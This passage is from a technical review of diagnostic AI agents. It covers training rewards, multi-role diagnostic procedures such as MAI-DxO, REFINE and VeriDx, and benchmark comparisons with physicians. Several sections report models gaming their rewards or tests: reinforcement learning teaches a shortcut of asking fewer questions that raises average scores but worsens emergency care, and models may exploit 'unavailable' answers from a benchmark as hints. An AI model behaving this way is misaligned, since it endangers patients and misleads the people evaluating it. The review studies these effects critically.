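Not all of these attempts were worth copying, so Hsu and colleagues filtered them with two knowledge graphs. The first filter counts the steps in PrimeKG between the model's leading diagnosis at each turn and the correct one. It finds the last turn whose diagnosis is no farther from the correct one than the first guess was, and cuts everything after it. For example, if the distances over four turns are 3, 4, 2 and 5, it keeps the first three turns. If every later diagnosis is farther away than the first guess, it discards the whole attempt.

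The second filter checks whether the tests drove the changes in the differential. It uses ClinGraph, a graph that links tests to diseases. For each diagnosis that has just entered or left the differential, the program counts the steps in the graph to the nearest test from the previous turn, then averages these counts. If the average is above a set limit, the program removes the turn that ordered those tests.

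The number of steps between two nodes in a graph is a rough measure of their medical closeness. Two diseases that both cause fever are only two steps apart in PrimeKG, even if they share little else. But the filter only needs to be right on average, because it selects training examples rather than making decisions about patients.

Hsu and colleagues used the resulting 32,681 training examples to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter medical model, which learned by copying other models' consultations instead of from its own. Its diagnostic accuracy rose from 51% to 74% on MedR-Bench, a test built by other researchers, and from 46% to 69% on the team's own 300 rare-disease cases. On MedR-Bench, the share of the recommended tests that the model ordered also rose, from 36% to 58%. The model overtook Baichuan-M3, one of its teacher models, whose accuracy on the two tests was 69% and 66%, but GPT-5.4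 remained well ahead at 81% and 82%. The gains are measured against the model before fine-tuning, so they don't show how much the graph filters contributed.

### Rewarding the evidence as well as the answer

DoctorAgent-RL adds the questioning that DiagAgent lacks. One model plays the doctor and another plays the patient, in dialogues of two to ten turns. The reward covers the diagnosis, the information obtained and compliance with a protocol.

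Zhan, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *TrustMed-RL*, cover more of the consultation. Their model interviews the patient, then chooses among 21 physical examinations, 42 tests and eight specialist departments, and a typical case takes 20 to 30 decisions. The reward for a diagnosis depends on how much of the evidence the model had read:

$$R=d\,\big(0.10+0.90\sqrt{c}\big)$$

Here $d$ is the credit for correctness, from 0 to 1, and $c$ is the share of the case's imaging records for which the model obtained a specialist's report. A correct diagnosis scores 1 if the model obtained every report, 0.55 if it obtained a quarter of them, and 0.10 if it obtained none. A wrong diagnosis scores 0, so the model can't gain points just by ordering tests.

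The 8-billion-parameter model diagnosed 37.1% of 2,500 rare-disease cases, 12.4 points more than after supervised fine-tuning alone. When Zhan and colleagues also required the model to have obtained at least half of the supporting test findings, it scored 32.5%, 6.8 points above GPT-4o. Physicians reviewed 200 of its correct diagnoses and rated 83% of them 4 or 5 out of 5 for being grounded in the evidence. The formula treats every report as equally useful and always gives a higher reward for an additional one, so by itself it teaches the model to be thorough but not when to stop.

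### What outcome rewards teach: three simulators with known answers

In all these studies, it is hard to tell whether a model that asks three questions is efficient or careless, because nobody knows the best possible sequence of questions for a real case. Murphy and Saenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, avoided this problem by inventing three small medical worlds in which a program can compute the best policy exactly.

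| Task | Decision | Findings to ask about | Final actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refill | Whether to renew a prescription | 12 | 5 |
| Diagnostics | How urgently to treat chest or abdominal pain | 18 | 5 |
| Dosing | How much blood thinner to give | 6 | 3 |

Every simulated patient has a hidden state, such as no, moderate or high risk, and a fixed yes or no for each finding. The model asks about one finding at a time and then commits to an action. Its score is

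$$R=U[\mu][a]-0.03\,n$$

where $U[\mu][a]$ is the value of action $a$ for a patient in state $\mu$, and $n$ is the number of questions. An action worth 0.90 after three questions scores 0.81. Because Murphy and Saenz set all the probabilities and values themselves, a program can work through every possible answer and find the policy with the highest expected score. In the diagnostics task that policy asks 3.9 questions on average.

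They trained MedGemma 4B, a small medical model, by reinforcement learning, with eight attempts at each case. The main comparison was between rewarding only the final score and adding credit for questions that reduce uncertainty:

$$R_{train}=U[\mu][a]-0.03\,n+\lambda\sum_t\big(H_{t-1}-H_t\big)$$

$H_t$ is the entropy of the hidden state after the answer at turn $t$. Averaged over the possible answers, each difference is the question's information gain. Murphy and Saenz used the credit only in training and scored every model with the plain formula, so a model could not do well on the tests just by collecting credit.

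The table gives the diagnostics results on 60 new patients. The moderate-risk column gives the share of patients for whom at least one of 12 attempts scored about as well as the best policy.

| Training | Average score | High-risk score | Moderate-risk cases | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.251 | 0.160 | 26% | 2.5 |
| Final score only | 0.285 | 0.098 | 38% | 1.8 |
| With credit for information | 0.313 | 0.157 | 67% | 2.1 |
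| Separate phases for asking and deciding | 0.304 | 0.158 | 74% | 5.0 |

Training on the final score alone raised the model's average score but made it worse at handling emergencies. In one case, where a patient with abdominal pain has a hidden emergency, the best policy asks about four findings and starts emergency treatment, scoring 0.83. The trained model's most common response was to ask one question and admit the patient to hospital, which scored 0.17. Admission is a safe middle choice for most patients, but a few need treatment immediately.

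The best policy under the same reward asks about twice as many questions, so the reward itself doesn't favour this shortcut. The model seems to learn it because training finds it first. Dropping a question raises the reward by 0.03 immediately in every case, while asking one helps only if the model also understands the answer and changes its decision.

Training with credit for information gave higher scores on every measure in the table than training on the final score alone. The best-supported gain is on the 35 moderate-risk patients. The average score rose only modestly, and the ranges over three training runs overlap. Even with credit, the model asked far fewer than the 3.9 questions it should ask, and it asked only 1.1 to 1.5 on the high-risk patients.

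The evidence on high-risk patients is very limited, because the test set had only two of them. The claim that credit makes the model more stable in emergencies is based on one patient, whom one of the three training runs without credit lost and the other runs handled. Murphy and Saenz call these figures illustrative.

The formula may explain why the gain was not larger. The intermediate entropies in the sum cancel, so the total credit is $\lambda$ times the drop in entropy from the start of the dialogue to the end. The model receives this total as part of a single reward for the whole dialogue, which does not distinguish the questions that reduced uncertainty from those that did not.

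Splitting the consultation into an asking phase and a deciding phase, each with its own reward, gave the best results on both high-risk patients partway through training. But Murphy and Saenz chose that point using the test set, and the advantage had disappeared by the end of training. The model had also started asking too many questions, including of patients with nothing seriously wrong.

### Tuning the credit, and repairing a bad start

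The right weight $\lambda$ depends on the task. In the dosing task the best policy asks about 2.8 questions. The model asked 1.4 with no credit, 1.2 with $\lambda$ at 0.03, 2.7 at 0.1 and 4.1 at 0.2. Murphy and Saenz explain that a useful question in this task reduces the entropy by about 0.33, so with $\lambda$ at 0.1 it adds 0.033 to the reward, just over the 0.03 penalty for asking. Yet the model with $\lambda$ at 0.1 scored slightly lower on average than the untrained one (−0.036 against −0.022). Even the best policy gains little from asking in this task, and a model can ask a sensible number of questions without choosing the right ones.

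Most developers fine-tune a model on good examples before reinforcement learning, so Murphy and Saenz tried that. In the refill task, fine-tuning taught the model a careful protocol with an average of 2.8 questions, and its high-risk score rose from 0.151 to 0.195. Reinforcement learning then cut the questions to 1.3 and the high-risk score to 0.032. The average score rose from 0.318 to 0.431, so a developer watching only that score would have missed the decline in high-risk cases. Credit for information hardly helped here (1.6 questions and a high-risk score of 0.043).

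In the last experiment, Murphy and Saenz left most of the emergencies out of the fine-tuning examples and tested the model on 200 patients, 14 of them at high risk. Its average score was good, at 0.337, but its high-risk score was −0.285. Even so, at least one of its 12 attempts found the right procedure for every high-risk patient. Reinforcement learning with credit raised the high-risk score to 0.092, but only 14% of the high-risk patients then had a successful attempt, and the average fell to 0.236. When they left out all the emergencies, the model never chose emergency treatment, so training had nothing to reinforce.

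The patients are toy examples with yes-or-no findings, the researchers chose the values in $U$, and the model is small. Apart from the comparison in the diagnostics task, each result comes from one training run. A larger model might not take the same shortcuts. But the mechanism requires only a penalty for asking questions and a shortage of emergencies, and real training has both. DiagAgent's reward favors fewer turns, and its headline results are averages that would not show worse performance on rare emergencies.

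### A panel of simulated doctors: MAI-DxO

The other approach leaves the model's weights alone. Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, describe MAI-DxO, a Microsoft system in which one language model plays five doctors who discuss the case before each step:

- Dr. Hypothesis keeps the three likeliest diagnoses with their probabilities and updates them after every finding.
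- Dr. Test-Chooser picks up to three tests that best separate those diagnoses.
- Dr. Challenger looks for contrary evidence and proposes tests that could disprove the leading diagnosis.
- Dr. Stewardship suggests cheaper tests that would give the same answer and rejects expensive ones that are unlikely to help.
- Dr. Checklist makes sure that the test names are valid and the reasoning is consistent.

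The panel then asks questions, orders tests, or gives a diagnosis if its certainty is high enough. In one version, a separate program also adds up the bill and lets the panel cancel an order after seeing the price. The procedure resembles NEOMYCIN, in which Clancey and Letsinger kept general rules about asking separate from the medical facts, but here the facts come from the language model, so nobody has to write them down.

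Nori and colleagues tested it on SDBench, a set of 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The program or doctor being tested starts with two or three sentences about the patient and must request everything else from another model, the gatekeeper, which has the full case. At first the gatekeeper replied "not available" when a test was missing from the published case, but this revealed which requests did not lead toward the diagnosis. It now invents a result that fits the case. (MedAction's cases still return "unavailable", so the models trained on them may have learned to use such hints.) Physicians reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies and found none that revealed the diagnosis.

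Each visit costs a fixed $300, and a program prices each test by matching it to a billing code and a hospital's price list. The table gives the share of correct diagnoses and the average bill. The models worked on all 304 cases, and the physicians worked on the 56 newest.

| Diagnostician | Correct (%) | Cost per case ($) |
|---|---|---|
| 21 physicians | 19.9 | 2,963 |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3 | 2,745 |
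| o3 alone | 78.6 | 7,850 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, with a budget | 79.9 | 2,396 |
| MAI-DxO with o3, no budget | 81.9 | 4,735 |
| Several MAI-DxO panels with o3 | 85.5 | 7,184 |

With OpenAI's o3, the strongest model tested, the panel raised accuracy by only 3.3 points, a difference that could be due to chance. But it cut costs by 40% without a budget and by about 70% with one. Across all the models tested, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 points, with the largest gains for the weaker models.

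In one case, a patient in hospital for alcohol withdrawal had drunk hand sanitiser. Working alone, o3 suspected an antibiotic, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at a cost of $3,431. The panel considered poisons available in a hospital, asked about hand sanitiser, and confirmed the diagnosis for $795. Nori and colleagues chose this example, but it shows a kind of question that an information-gain rule over a symptom graph would never produce, because no graph lists hand sanitiser as a symptom.

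### The comparison with physicians, and the journal version

MAI-DxO made the news for the claim that it is four times as accurate as doctors. The 21 doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, and 17 worked in primary care. They could not use search engines, partly because the cases are online. The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* points out that the doctors also worked without colleagues, specialists or textbooks, and asks whether the system can recognise common diseases as well as rare ones.

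The second objection is more serious. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that SDBench contains no healthy patients or harmless complaints, so they could not measure false alarms. A system that suspected a rare disease in everyone would do well on these cases and badly in a clinic. The best of the physicians solved only 41% of the cases, which also shows how unusual they are.

The journal version appeared in *Science* in October 2026. Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO was more than twice as accurate as general physicians. A Korean news report, *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026), gives the underlying figures. MAI-DxO solved 83% of the 304 cases, while physicians solved 22% without reference material and 36% with textbooks and web searches. The comparison with physicians who used references is fairer, and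 it reduces the system's advantage from nearly four times to 2.3 times.

A second test used patients admitted through American emergency departments. MAI-DxO was right in 80% of these cases and physicians in 47%. This result probably matters more than the first, because these patients are more like a hospital's everyday patients. But the test compared the whole system with physicians, so it doesn't show how much the panel added to the underlying model.

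According to 박, the news site TechCrunch objected that specialists or teams handle such difficult cases in real hospitals. Microsoft has arranged a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), the simulation has not yet established any effect on patients' outcomes.

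### Checking a diagnosis for missing evidence: REFINE

MAI-DxO runs a debate before each step, whereas REFINE, the procedure Long and colleagues tested on their EviMed benchmark, checks the diagnosis after proposing it. One model, the collector, questions the patient and orders tests until it judges that it has enough information. A second step organises the findings into a summary, a third proposes a diagnosis, and a fourth, the verifier, checks whether the findings fully support it. If they don't, the verifier lists what is missing and the collector continues. The consultation ends when the verifier finds no gap or the turns run out.

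Averaged over EviMed's five sources, GPT-5-mini diagnosed 40.7% of cases correctly in a plain consultation and 51.5% with REFINE. Long and colleagues also tried a simpler procedure, in which the model finishes its questions, summarises the conversation and diagnoses from the summary. This reached 51.0%, so GPT-5-mini made nearly all of its gain without REFINE's verifier. This fits the MediQ result, where rewriting the dialogue as a paragraph improved GPT-3.5's answers. The verifier improved information coverage more, to 56.4% with REFINE from 51.9% with the summary alone. For the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, REFINE was also ahead on diagnoses, but by less than two points.

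In the most interesting experiment, Long and colleagues used Qwen2.5-7B, a small model that asks many questions but diagnoses poorly, as the collector and GPT-5-mini for the other roles.

| Collector | Other three roles | Information coverage (%) | Correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.0 | 26.6 |
| GPT-5-mini | Qwen2.5-7B | 53.0 | 27.1 |
| GPT-5-mini | GPT-5-mini | 56.4 | 51.5 |
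| Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 63.9 | 58.2 |

The mixed team beat a team using GPT-5-mini in every role by 6.7 percentage points, or 67 of the 1,000 cases, and its advantage was largest on the rare diseases. The same small collector found 18 percentage points more of the evidence when GPT-5-mini was the checker than when Qwen was. So part of the skill of asking is noticing what is missing, and a stronger model can do that from outside the conversation. The arrangement is also cheap to run, because the small model handles most of the turns.

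### Giving each diagnosis a list of obligations: VeriDx

REFINE's verifier judges from its own knowledge whether evidence is missing. Cao and Chen (2026), in *VeriDx*, give the verifier a written standard. Language models extracted a profile of each respiratory disease from 2,563 guidelines and reference documents, and physicians reviewed the profiles. Each one lists:

- the typical picture of the disease, with findings that support it and findings that count against it
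- the diseases most easily confused with it
- information to look for and examinations that the doctor must not skip
- the conditions for closing the case

When the model names a disease, the program looks up that disease's profile and marks each obligation as satisfied, unresolved or violated. An unchecked finding counts as unresolved, not absent. The program can then make limited corrections. It may add a neglected alternative or a missing test, hold back a final diagnosis, or remove a disease if there is explicit evidence against it.

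Cao and Chen tested this with GPT-5.5 on 188 real respiratory cases, each presented in three fixed stages. Removing the profiles lowered the score for revising the differential from 0.68 to 0.36, for planning examinations from 0.64 to 0.33, and for the final diagnosis from 0.71 to 0.62. Removing only the check on closing the case lowered the first two scores to 0.50 and 0.46. Profiles written by specialists did only slightly better than the extracted ones, which suggests that guidelines contain most of what the verifier needs.

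This is stronger evidence for structured knowledge than most of the graph studies offer, because the model, cases and procedure stayed the same. However, the other checks all depend on the profiles, so removing the profiles also disables most of the verifier. The study lacks a control in which the verifier has the same guidelines as plain text. In the staged test without VeriDx, the older Qwen2.5-14B had an accuracy of 0.56 and GPT-5.5 only 0.30, which is hard to believe as a ranking of diagnostic skill. VeriDx can also improve the tests a model recommends, but the cases release their information on a fixed schedule, so a bad choice doesn't change what the model sees next.

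### AMIE: practice and procedure together

Google's AMIE has used both practice and a procedure. It learned to conduct a diagnostic dialogue through simulated consultations, and Zhan and colleagues describe a later version, which also handles images, that moves through set phases of a conversation and tracks missing information. The result most relevant to inquiry is still that AMIE outperformed primary-care physicians in the trial with actors as patients. In its static test on *New England Journal of Medicine* cases, as Nori and colleagues point out, AMIE received a case summary and listed ten possible diagnoses, so its good results there can't be compared with MAI-DxO's.

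### Cost, reliability and transfer

Learning by practice takes a lot of work up front, but the trained model is easy to run. TrustMed-RL's training took 256 rounds of 144 consultations each, nearly 37,000 consultations, and people had to mark up more than 24,000 images for the cases. Murphy and Saenz's runs took only six to eight hours on two small machines, but their patients are far simpler. Once trained, a model works alone, and several of these models have just 8 billion parameters, so a hospital could run one on its own computers.

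A procedure needs no training and works with a new model as soon as it is released. It uses more computing for each patient, because the model generates text for several roles at every turn. Nori and colleagues put this at about 15 cents a case, which is very small compared with a test bill of more than $2,000.

One advantage of a procedure for reliability is that people can read it. If a hospital wants every patient with chest pain checked early for a torn aorta, it can add that to the instructions. The model may still carry them out badly, but people can see from the transcript whether it asked. After reinforcement learning, people can discover that a model has stopped asking about emergencies only by testing it on enough of them, and two are too few. Neither SDBench nor EviMed reports how often a system misses urgent diagnoses in particular, so the case for procedures rests on easier inspection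 rather than measured safety.

Both approaches transfer to some extent. DiagAgent kept an accuracy lead of under four points outside its own hospital's data, and MedAction's model improved by 23 points on a test built by other researchers. MAI-DxO raised the accuracy of models from six families, although Nori and colleagues developed it mostly with one of them. Its gains were largest for the weaker models, whereas REFINE improved Qwen2.5-7B by only about four points and GPT-5-mini by eleven. A likely reason is that a model needs some minimum ability to play the roles a procedure assigns it, and even the weaker models that Nori and colleagues tested had it. A very small model may gain more from training than from a procedure.

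### What structured knowledge adds to each

The systems that learn by practice use structured knowledge mostly during training. MedAction uses two graphs to choose which consultations the model should copy. TrustMed-RL uses three disease vocabularies to match different names for the same diagnosis, so that training doesn't penalise a correct answer for its wording. Neither model uses a graph during a patient consultation.

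MAI-DxO has no medical graph. Its only structured resource is the list of billing codes that supplies the prices, which its rule for choosing tests needs and medical ontologies lack. VeriDx depends most heavily on structured knowledge. Its profiles record the evidence against a disease, what the disease is easily mistaken for and when a doctor may stop looking, and they resemble what Clancey and Letsinger had to add to MYCIN's facts.

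Better graphs could help practice most by letting trainers reward a model's questions for the information they gain. Murphy and Saenz could calculate that reward exactly because they had invented the probabilities, but most graphs of real diseases don't contain probabilities. According to Nori and colleagues, the Bayesian diagnostic systems of earlier decades were slow to spread, largely because experts had to supply the probabilities by hand. A graph with measured frequencies would let a trainer reward a good question even when the diagnosis turned out wrong, but nobody has yet trained a model that way on real cases.
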